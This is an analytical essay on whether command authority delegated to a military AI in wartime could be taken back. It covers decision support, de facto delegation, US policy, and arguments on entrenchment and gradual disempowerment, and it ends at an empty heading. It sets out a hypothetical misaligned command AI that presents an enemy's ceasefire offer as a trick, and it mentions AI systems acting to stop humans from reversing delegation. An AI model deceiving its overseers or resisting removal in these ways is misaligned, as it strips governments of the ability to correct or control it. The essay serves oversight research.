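# The case that command authority given to AI in wartime could be taken back afterward

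## What it means to give an AI command authority and to take it back

Command authority is the recognized power to give orders that forces must carry out. The general who orders an attack has it, unlike the staff officer who recommends one. Some writers on AI risk fear that a state which gave this power to an AI during a war could not take it back, even if the AI turned out to have goals that nobody intended. Skeptics doubt that the arrangement would become permanent, arguing that civilians would still control the money and the machines, and that software is easier to replace than officers.

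Suppose a country is under attack by hundreds of drones at a time. Its headquarters needs forty minutes to match incoming reports to available guns and aircraft, and by then most of the targets have moved. In the second year of the war, the government lets an AI assign targets and move brigades. Units have standing orders to comply, and officers at headquarters watch on a screen and can object. Fewer soldiers die. The war ends in a ceasefire, and a year later a new defense minister proposes to return these decisions to people. Nothing has gone visibly wrong. The general staff points out that the neighbor across the ceasefire line still runs a similar system, and that the majors who used to do this work by hand have retired or taken other jobs. Can the minister still take command authority back from the AI?

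### What a state might hand over

What it means to take command authority back from an AI depends partly on what the government gave away, and the term "military AI" covers very different systems. Decision support is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a human formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Developers now train them on data, and a current system may identify tanks in drone video, combine those sightings with radar tracks and intercepted calls, and rank courses of action for a commander. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military.

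An autonomous weapon differs from an AI with command authority. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines it as any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air and homes in on radars, already fitted that description in the late 1980s. A Harpy can strike without further human approval, but it doesn't command anyone. A person decides where and when to launch it, and a government can stop launching it.

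De facto delegation is harder to see because humans still sign the orders, even though they nearly always approve what the AI proposes. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes how a headquarters could get there without anyone choosing it. At first the software gathers data and makes recommendations. Later it also filters and ranks the options before a person sees them, while the pace of operations leaves less time to look for others. Users who have watched the system perform well then question it less. When this leads them to accept its recommendations without adequate checking, psychologists call it automation bias. The essay offers no measurements of how often this process occurs.

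Lavender, an Israeli system that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among deployed tools for command and targeting, may be a military case of delegated command authority. That depends on how often the officers who reviewed its output rejected it. There is no sharp line between decision support and delegation, but a headquarters that rejects one proposal in five is using decision support, while one that rejects one in a thousand has delegated, even if an officer signs off on each proposal.

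A brigade commander has formal command authority, which means her battalions must move when she orders them to, and a subordinate who refuses is held accountable. To give an AI the same authority, a state would need a law, regulation or order that obliges units to obey the system as they would a superior officer. The government in the scenario did this through its standing orders, which makes the minister's task easier in one respect because she has a document to cancel. With de facto delegation there would be no such document, because humans would officially still be making the decisions.

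### What could be wrong with the AI

A government might want its authority back because the war is over or, more worryingly, because the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its operators don't intend.

This can happen without sabotage or any malfunction in the ordinary sense. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs score well on some measure that stands in for what they want, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. Suppose developers trained a command AI on simulated campaigns and scored it on enemy losses relative to its own side's. It might come to pursue a high ratio for its own sake. In most battles, that goal and the goal of winning the war lead to the same orders, so the AI looks like a gifted commander to its operators. The goals conflict when the enemy offers terms, because a ceasefire would end the war but also any chance of improving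 the ratio. An AI pursuing the ratio would have a reason to present the offer as a trick.

Ordinary error is usually easier to notice than misalignment. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest terrain and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The model has the right goal but fails to achieve it, and after enough mistakes somebody is likely to complain. A misaligned AI, however, may perform superbly for years. The definition therefore has to cover any system whose goals are wrong, whether or not this shows in its behavior, even though that makes misalignment hard for investigators to prove.

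### Grades of revocation, and the steps each one needs

Revocation means taking back authority given to an AI, in law and in practice. It comes in three grades. The smallest is a model swap, in which the government replaces one AI model with another but leaves the AI's role unchanged. The US Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records a presidential order of February 27, 2026 that federal agencies stop using the technology of Anthropic, whose model Claude was in use inside Maven. Replacing Claude there is a model swap. A swap fixes a fault only if the new model doesn't share it, and the new model may well share it if developers trained both in much the same way.

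A government can also narrow the role. The AI might go on directing air defense against incoming missiles, where seconds count, but need a human order before it moves a brigade or strikes near a city. The largest step is to return the decisions to humans, which is what the minister is asking for. Her officers could keep the same maps and sensor feeds, and perhaps some of the same recommendations, as long as they really made the decisions themselves.

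Evidence about one grade is not enough to draw conclusions about another. For example, a ministry that can change suppliers in a month may still be unable to run a corps headquarters without AI.

Revocation requires the same three steps at every grade. Someone must notice a reason to revoke, someone with authority must decide to do it, and people must then carry out the decision.

Annett and Giordano describe one way that commanders can fail to notice errors. If commanders learn the results of their operations through the same data systems that shaped their decisions, they infer outcomes they never observe, and an error can seem to be confirmed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, which surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's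 more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey can't establish a general failure rate, but it does show that monitoring cannot be taken for granted. The office that helps teach the department's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February.

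Who can take command authority back from an AI depends on how it was given. If it was granted formally, a minister, a president or a legislature will usually have to end it. Under de facto delegation, a single commander could start taking it back immediately by reading the AI's proposals properly and refusing the bad ones, though only for her own headquarters and only if she had the time. In either case, whoever has the power to take authority back must also want to do so, whatever the armed forces advise.

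Publishing a decree revokes the AI's command authority only in law. Carrying it out requires units to stop obeying the system, technicians to cut its access to the networks that transmit orders, and trained people to take over its work. If enemy forces are still at the front line, those people may have to take over the same day.

If any one step fails, the AI stays in command for the time being. For it to stay in command permanently, at least one step would have to fail every time anyone tried again, including under later ministers and after later scandals. People who argue that the AI would keep command permanently have to explain why this would happen.

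### How things stood in late 2026

Maven is the closest case to this scenario that the public can examine in detail. It grew out of a program that began in 2017 by labeling drone imagery. According to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, which draws on Reuters, by March 2026 it was a command-and-control platform that analyzed battlefield data and identified targets. It was also the US military's primary AI operating system when American forces had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in three weeks. That month, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own approved line of continuing funding. In September, Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data.

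Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. This is a supplier's description of its own product, and even if it is accurate, it establishes only who formally approves the targets. The description would fit both a headquarters that scrutinizes every target and one that approves nearly all of them in seconds, so it is not enough to distinguish decision support from de facto delegation.

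The main US policy on human control is Directive 3000.09. Its latest version is the January 2023 text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March. The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Annett and Giordano overstate the directive when they take it to mandate human involvement in every operational engagement of an AI-based system. The Congressional Research Service's note on the Anthropic dispute (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own without a human "in the loop" at the moment of attack.

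The directive backs that requirement with a review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that target equipment to defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which is a considerable exception in wartime. Several of the checks before fielding bear directly on revocation. Reviewers must verify that trained operators have clear procedures for switching functions off, that monitoring is in place, and that developers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

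The directive expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, however, and on a plain reading an AI that plans a campaign and sends orders to human crews is not a weapon system. But the directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous only if an operator selects its targets, and it defines an operator as a person. A missile battery that fired at whatever an AI listed, with no person choosing the targets, would therefore arguably be part of an autonomous weapon and need the full review. If an officer clicked "approve" on each line, the battery probably would not fall into that category. If so, the policy covers a fully automatic chain but not de facto delegation. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, are broader. They call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but the directive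 provides no senior review to enforce them for software outside weapons. The directive also does not bind other agencies. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

Congress has so far mostly added reporting requirements. The *Defense Primer* lists one relevant provision in each of the last three defense authorization acts, the annual laws that set defense policy. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act, the latest in force, requires notice to Congress of any waiver. These requirements could help legislators notice a problem,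 but none of the three provisions sets a minimum level of human control.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that would require AI systems to have human supervision, a means to intervene or terminate, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It bears on taking authority back as well, because the Pentagon would have to study how AI use affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". The House committee's sparer version tells the Pentagon to update its own directive. None of this was law by mid-November. The House narrowly passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version the same month in protest over the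 war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the legislation's future uncertain after the elections. International law offers no firmer rule yet. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that governments remained sharply divided at UN talks in Geneva in March, with several pressing for binding language on human judgment and control.

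The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command that would put a human in charge of machines, not give command authority to an AI. Vincent (2026) reported on December 2 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The commander would be a four-star officer in charge of drones and robots and would need Senate confirmation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

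No state is publicly known to have formally given an AI command authority. This is only limited evidence that none has, since Wood and colleagues warn that much about military AI is classified or only partly public, and several armies could have delegated authority in practice without documenting it. Whether a state could take such authority back is therefore a hypothetical question, and the evidence on it is indirect. It has to come from other powers that governments delegated under threat and later tried to recover, from how armed forces have treated new technology, from experiments on AI models, and from the one occasion in 2026 when a government ordered a model removed from systems already in use.

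## The skeptics' argument that the authority stays revocable

An AI would have command authority only because people had ordered their forces to obey it, and skeptics argue that people could withdraw that order. In some respects, a popular general is harder to remove than an AI. If a president dismisses him, he can give interviews, testify before the legislature and run for office, and officers who owe him their careers may take his side. An AI has no legal standing to contest its removal, no budget and no constituency of its own, although companies and officers may come to depend on it.

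Armies already delegate authority without giving it up. Under a doctrine called mission command, a commander states what she wants achieved and leaves her subordinates to work out how. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) extends this to uncrewed vehicles. The commander keeps ultimate authority over the mission and delegates parts of its execution to AI-enabled systems.

Australian defense policy similarly requires an identifiable officer to answer for what each AI-enabled function does, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Nobody can transfer that accountability to a technology, and officers must document every delegation. The paper proposes enforcing this chain of delegation in software, with digital credentials that limit what each delegate may do and trace back to the accountable officer. A government with such a system could presumably revoke a delegate's authority by canceling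 its credentials.

Rules like these determine who is legally responsible, but an officer can be accountable for decisions she no longer knows how to make without the AI. The argument also applies better to a formal grant of authority than to de facto delegation, where there is no order to withdraw.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general case that people will keep control of AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how organizations worked. They expect control to be "primarily in the hands of people and organizations" even when AI is far more advanced.

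Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control in two steps: more capable AI systems acquire more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, so they concentrate on preventing capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Their tools include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system can access. They also expect organizations to test an AI on minor matters before trusting it with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would never be given a consequential job.

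That filter works less well against an AI whose wrong goal produces good results. The command AI that pursues a high ratio of enemy losses to its own side's could pass every test until the enemy offered terms. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider systems that behave well only until they have enough power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect other AI tools to help detect it. They also think control will be easier if AI doesn't become superhumanly persuasive, a condition that matters a lot when the system briefs the general staff every morning. They concede that when a human must approve every AI action, either the human tends to become a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. In a headquarters, rubber-stamping the AI's decisions would in effect delegate command to it.

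Their argument is mostly about withholding power from AI, but the defense minister has to take back power that her government has already given away. They also "explicitly exclude military AI" from their analysis, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics. The exclusion is sensible because they rely heavily on market forces to keep humans in control. A business that deploys error-prone AI loses money, but an army at war has no customers to lose. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, argues that the factors that usually slow adoption are weak in the military.

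Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from saying that AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying that AI resembles earlier technologies. This second objection applies to command authority too, since a headquarters that delegates a little more each year may find that authority just as hard to take back as if it had handed it over suddenly.

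### Whether war makes human judgment more valuable

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), a paper about war, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay argue that machine learning makes prediction, or filling in missing information from data, cheaper. This raises the value of the things prediction has to be combined with, including good data and the judgment to decide which outcomes are worth having. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short presentation of the same argument, concludes that strategy and leadership "cannot be automated".

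Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by how much data they have and how difficult their judgments are. Logistics has plenty of data and clear goals, so machines should do well at it. Strategy and command have sparse data and difficult judgments, which favors people. The exception is when people can specify in advance what to do under which conditions, because a machine can then apply one human judgment to many cases. Shooting down drones in a mass raid arguably qualifies, while moving a brigade usually doesn't. If this is right, the minister is more likely to find an AI running air defense than the whole war.

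The exception has a drawback when the AI is misaligned. If developers specify the wrong goal, the AI applies their mistake to every case, and fewer officers make their own judgments, which might expose it.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, expects war to frustrate automation. In his analysis, war has trouble meeting nearly all of the eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks suited to machine learning. Developers need many examples to train on, for instance, but wars are rare and each differs from the last. The thing a model learns about shouldn't change quickly, but enemies adapt. Only the condition that users tolerate some error looks easier to meet in war.

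Lindsay also cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising the Reagan administration's missile defense program. Parnas argued that nobody could test the program's software under realistic conditions before its first use. In his experience, military software became reliable only after programmers had repaired it in the field, sometimes flying to ships by helicopter. Lindsay concludes that armies with more AI will depend more on people.

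This would make a revocation easier to carry out, because many people would work directly on the system. But the technicians who can repair an AI could not fill in for the majors needed to run a headquarters without it.

More importantly, Lindsay forecasts that military automation will disappoint, and he doesn't discuss taking authority back from an AI. If he is right, states will rarely give an AI command, and those that do may be glad to take it back. The minister's problem would then be less likely to arise, but his forecast offers her little guidance on what she can do after an AI has performed well for years. The forecast also predates several years of rapid progress in AI, and Maven's use in the war with Iran suggests that the fog of war has not kept AI out of targeting.

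Judgment can also become more valuable without people exercising more of it. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) found that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of human judgment and lowers the returns to others. They also concluded that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. This qualification is notable because Goldfarb also co-wrote the argument about war.

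In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Branka Marijan warns that faster targeting could make human judgment "procedural rather than reflective". A writer for CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects the line between machine prediction and human judgment to blur. An officer who picks one of three plans ranked by software is still using judgment, but the software has already discarded all the plans except those three.

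### Four arguments and the steps they support

Four more specific arguments concern the three steps of revocation: noticing a reason to revoke, deciding to revoke, and carrying out the decision.

The argument from civilian control is that legislators approve the funding, ministers sign the contracts, and the AI runs on computers that somebody can switch off. It mainly supports the second step, because it identifies people who have the power to decide. It also supports the third to the extent that civilians can cut off the AI's access themselves.

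Military conservatism supports the third step. If armed forces resist change, they will probably keep some old procedures and some people who know them, and those people could take over when the AI is removed.

Commanders also have an interest in getting their authority back. A general who resented the AI would have a motive to look for its mistakes, which supports the first step, and commanders would press ministers to return their authority, which supports the second. But Lindsay points out that the military services also have reasons to oversell AI.

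Finally, a state can replace software faster than it can train a new officer corps. This supports the third step, but only when the state swaps one model for another.

None of the writers cited above makes the first three arguments about an AI with command authority. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, come close to making the fourth. They propose that armies treat commercial models as replaceable parts inside a state-owned structure. The state's own software would assign tasks to models, enforce limits, keep logs and allow a quick return to an earlier version. No model's output could trigger an attack directly. Wei and Shu would ask about any system whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

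Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual rather than experimental. They describe what a reversible system might look like but give no evidence that armies have built one. Their main worry is also suppliers' leverage, not the AI's goals. An army could pass their test by switching from one company's AI to another's, even if none of its officers could do the work. They do want systems to have a fallback mode for when no suitable model is available, which would help return the role to humans if the army kept enough trained staff to use it.

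These arguments give the least support to the claim that people would notice a reason to revoke the AI's authority. Skeptics have a reasonable answer for the period after a war, because peace is itself a reason to revoke and nobody could miss it. The minister could then act without proof that the AI is misaligned. But if the general staff persuades her that the danger has not passed, she may well need to show that something is wrong with the AI.

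### How the safeguards combine

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four safeguards works 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If any one safeguard is enough, revocation fails only when all four fail. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8 percent, so revocation succeeds about 99 percent of the time. If all four must work, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

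Narayanan and Kapoor write of "multiple layers of protection" against catastrophic misalignment, which suggests that any one layer might be enough. One layer is often enough to keep an AI from getting power, because a budget office or a safety regulator can block a system on its own. But taking power back requires several people to act. Cutting off funding doesn't train anyone to direct air defense, and a replacement model is useless until someone decides to install it.

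Revocation requires one working safeguard from each of two pairs, rather than all four. Either civilian control or commanders' interest could lead to a decision to revoke, although under a formal grant the commanders would have to work through the minister. Either conservatism or replaceable software could make it possible to carry out that decision, since experienced officers or another program might take over. Each pair has a 91 percent chance that at least one safeguard works, and the chance that both pairs do is about 83 percent. Someone must also notice a reason to revoke. If that happens 70 percent of the time, the overall chance of revocation falls to 58 percent.

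These figures count revocation as a success whether officers or another program takes over the work. Returning the role to humans requires people who can do the job. Replaceable software can't supply them, so this route depends on conservatism alone, and its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.91 × 0.7, or about 45 percent. Replacing the model with another program has the same chance, because it depends on replaceable software instead of conservatism.

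Skeptics can fairly reply that a government may try more than once to take back command. If each attempt has a 24 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 94 percent of the time. On these assumptions, the AI would be unlikely to keep command permanently.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently, though. If the neighbor across the ceasefire line starts massing troops, the minister may lose her nerve, the legislature may keep paying, the generals may stop asking for their authority back, and nobody may want to install unfamiliar software. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a threat that disables all four safeguards at once, while each safeguard still works 70 percent of the time overall. If any one safeguard is enough, the chance of success falls from 99 percent to 80 percent. Adding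 more safeguards of the same kind can't raise it above 80 percent, because the threat would disable those too.

The same change helps if all four safeguards must work. It raises the chance of success from 24 percent to about 47 percent, because more of the failures happen together instead of spoiling separate attempts. If the safeguards always worked or failed together, four would be equivalent to one, and the chance would be 70 percent on either reading. Trying again helps less when the cause of failure persists. If the threat lasts for decades, the minister's successors may fail for the same reason she did.

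The AI's own reports could also cause several checks to fail at once. Annett and Giordano warn about commanders who learn results through the systems that shaped their decisions, and the same warning could apply equally to ministers and legislators. If they all relied on the same misleading account of a campaign, none of them would see a reason to act. An inspector with separate sources, such as hospital records and interviews with prisoners, would add more protection than another committee reading the same reports.

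## The argument that the authority would become permanent

Writers who expect an AI to keep command permanently think that lasting dependence on it would weaken all of the skeptics' safeguards, so the safeguards would fail together and keep failing. These writers predict entrenchment, in which undoing a delegation becomes too damaging or too unpopular, or the delegation becomes too well defended to reverse.

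*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this argument in a few paragraphs. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They argue that once AI sets the pace of work in business, a firm needs more AI to keep up, which they call "self-reinforcing dependence". Eventually people lose the skills to take over again and can't switch the AI off without wrecking their livelihoods, a stage they call "irreversible entanglement". The problem is worse for armed forces, because an enemy that kept its AI would outmatch a force that gave its own up. "Unraveling AI from the military would endanger a nation's security," they write. In this account, officials hand power to AI through many small decisions that each save time or money, without the AI ever seizing it.

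The passage is a forecast, and it gives no example of an army that tried to remove an AI and failed. Its main comparison is with power grids, which nobody can shut down without immense cost. That supports a weaker conclusion than "irreversible", because a country that can't do without electricity can still change who runs the grid. The defense minister likewise wants to keep the computers but change who makes the decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues consider careful integration of AI into command and control increasingly essential to military strength, and they don't advise states to keep AI out of headquarters. They count human control over it among the problems that technical fixes alone won't solve.

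### How a general worry became a military one

An earlier source of the worry is *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment. He imagines AI systems that get steadily better at hitting measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, while people lose influence over where society is going. Some states try to slow down but fall behind economically and militarily. As armies automate, their leaders may one day give an order and find that nothing happens. Christiano writes that reducing dependence on these systems "might itself be very expensive", which is easier to defend than the claim that nobody could do it.

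The scene with the ignored order comes from the part of Christiano's essay about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave two separate reasons why people might be unable to reverse a mass delegation to AI: they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them. The entrenchment argument depends only on the first reason, although an AI that acted to keep its position would make the minister's task harder.

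*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their governments even if no AI were hostile and every system followed its instructions. The paper argues that governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow a government that has mistreated them. If AI does the soldiers' work, people lose that leverage. Competition pushes states in this direction, since a country that relies on humans for defense may be at a disadvantage against one that gives more power to AI. The resulting loss of influence "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme or power-grab".

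If a minister revokes an AI's command authority, human soldiers can return command to her by obeying her officers instead of the AI. Drone units that accept orders only through the AI's network would need new software, and perhaps new radios, before they could obey those officers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to like AI partly because a successfully controlled AI, unlike an official, doesn't build its own power base or challenge authority out of conviction. This fits the skeptics' comparison with a popular general, but it would also make a government more willing to give AI command in the first place.

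Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, apply the argument to armed forces in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They expect military leaders to compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems and conclude that the AI should take over, until refusing it looks irresponsible. They expect operations then to become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that nobody has yet formally defined gradual disempowerment, even for the military alone, and that people might cede their authority before anyone detected the change. Their argument therefore can't be used to judge how far this process has already gone in any army.

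War would probably speed this up. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Time pressure and shortages may lead a government at war to field an AI before fully checking it. In a long war, a state may also use AI to replace officials and officers it no longer has, which gives a misaligned system more information and power. Leaders who expect a decisive advantage may make early choices that constrain later ones. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and decline to put numbers on it. They note that armies also value predictable systems, and that the risk could shrink or even reverse if AI assisted human decision-makers rather than replacing them.

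### The wartime ratchet

The historical model for this argument comes from the economist Robert Higgs, whose book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) explains the growth of American government by a ratchet effect. In an account for Econlib, Higgs writes that governments expanded enormously during the world wars and gave up much of the expansion afterward, but never all of it. Some wartime powers survived in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Fifteen years of depression and war also led many Americans who had opposed big government in 1930 to support it. Scholars still use the framework, and *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a symposium devoted to it.

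The change in beliefs may be the closest parallel to AI command. Before the war, a proposal to let software move brigades would have shocked most voters and officers. By the time the minister wants to end the practice, many of them will credit it with saving their children or their soldiers, and her proposal will sound reckless.

Higgs includes figures on government spending that partly support his argument. Between 1913 and 1920, British spending rose from 12.7 to 26.2 percent of national output, while in Sweden, which stayed out of the First World War, it rose only from 10.4 to 10.9 percent. But by 1996 Sweden had reached 64.1 percent and Britain 43.0, so a government can also grow large without fighting a war. In Japan the share fell from 25.4 percent in 1937 to 17.5 percent in 1960, after a lost war and a foreign occupation, so wartime growth is not always permanent.

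Even if the ratchet effect applies, a government would take back part of the authority it gave away. The minister might recover control of the brigades while the AI kept air defense. Whether this would be enough depends on how much harm a misaligned AI could still do with its remaining authority. Spending is also a loose analogy for command, because a legislature can cut a budget by a tenth without anyone having to learn a new job, while officers who take over from an AI may have to learn one.

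### How dependence would build up

In the minister's country, the process begins when the AI does in seconds what took the old headquarters forty minutes. The enemy responds by moving its launchers sooner and sending drones in quicker succession. A human staff that was only slow at the start of the war would now miss nearly every launcher and drone, so using AI has helped create a kind of fighting that only AI can manage.

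The human staff then shrinks, though nobody has decided to abolish human command. The army is short of officers at the front, so it reassigns staff majors who now spend the day watching a screen. Staff colleges shorten the courses that taught the old methods, and ambitious captains who expect AI to take over staff work choose another specialty. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the economy, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, where people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make redundant.

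The officers who remain get less practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people may end up handling only unusual cases and critical failures, which would leave the minister's officers with the hardest decisions and none of the routine ones that used to train them. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which people who delegate more become less able to work alone, which gives them more reason to delegate.

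*The enrichment paradox* (2026) expresses the loss of skill as an equation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The paper models people as learning from the work they still do and forgetting as they delegate to AI. If the learning and forgetting rates are equal and ε, a small constant in the learning term, is negligible, people who delegate a quarter of their work settle at two-thirds of full skill, but those who delegate half lose nearly all their skill. The paper concludes that once skill is close to zero, even removing the AI can't restore it. But ε keeps learning slightly above zero, so the paper's equation implies that skill would recover slowly. With ε at 0.01 and no further delegation, people take more than four times as long to go from no skill to half of full skill as from a quarter to half. The model also leaves out teachers, such as retired majors or allied instructors.

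Meanwhile, engineers build other systems around the AI. Ammunition depots release shells based on its forecasts, allied headquarters adopt its message formats, and the army buys drones without a console for a human controller. Wei and Shu worry about suppliers' leverage, which increases once an institution has built its workflows around one family of models. The army would also have to rebuild those workflows if officers took over. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an organization can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

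By the time the minister proposes returning command to people, doing so would weaken the country for a while. New staff officers would have to learn the work while technicians rewired the depots and refitted the drones, and the neighbor across the ceasefire line could watch them do it. Fear that the neighbor might attack would be enough for the general staff to advise against the change, even if it had no attachment to the AI.

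The authority could become permanent even if the AI did exactly what its operators intended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control even if no AI gains it and the AI involved is far less capable than a superintelligence. If the AI is aligned, the country has lost the option of taking back command, which it may never need. But countries come to depend on an AI because it performs well, and a misaligned AI that pursues a high ratio of enemy losses to its own side's would also perform well for most of the war, so it would become as hard to remove as an aligned one.

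### When a government would revoke

The minister's colleagues might accept that the AI could be misaligned and still vote to keep it. Suppose they compare the expected losses on each side. They will revoke its authority only if:

p × L > C + G

The variable p is the leaders' estimate of the probability that the AI is misaligned, and L is the loss they expect if a misaligned AI stays in command. C is the cost of switching, including new training and equipment. G is the expected loss from being weaker in the meantime.

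Suppose L is 1,000, C is 5 and G is 30, in any unit the leaders like. G could be 30 if the country faces a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that does 1,000 units of damage, over the three years it takes to rebuild a human staff. The expected loss from revoking the AI's authority is then C + G, or 35. If the leaders put the probability of misalignment at 2 percent, the expected loss from keeping the AI is 20, so they keep it. At 5 percent the expected loss is 50, so they revoke its authority. The two options are equal at 3.5 percent, and above that revoking has the lower expected loss.

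These numbers are invented, but they show why entrenchment doesn't require leaders to be foolish or captured by the AI. Entrenchment also raises the dividing line over time, because every major who retires and every drone without a console adds to C or G. If the two together reach 100, leaders will keep the AI until they think it at least 10 percent likely to be misaligned. G could grow much larger if human officers would always be slower than the neighbor's AI, because the country would still be weaker after they were trained.

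Hendrycks and colleagues think leaders might accept risks of this size. They suggest officials in an AI race could tolerate a double-digit probability of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. With L at 1,000, the dividing line for the minister's colleagues would be as strict as Compton's only if the value lost by revoking the AI's authority were 0.003 instead of 35. Hendrycks and colleagues are writing about a race to automate AI research, though, and offer no evidence of what officials would accept in a military headquarters.

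The leaders' estimate of p can also be wrong. If the true probability is 5 percent but they believe it is 2 percent, they will keep an AI that they would remove if they knew the true figure. Years of victories will tend to lower their estimate, and will lower it just as much if the AI is misaligned but has a goal that produces victories.

### What preparation would change

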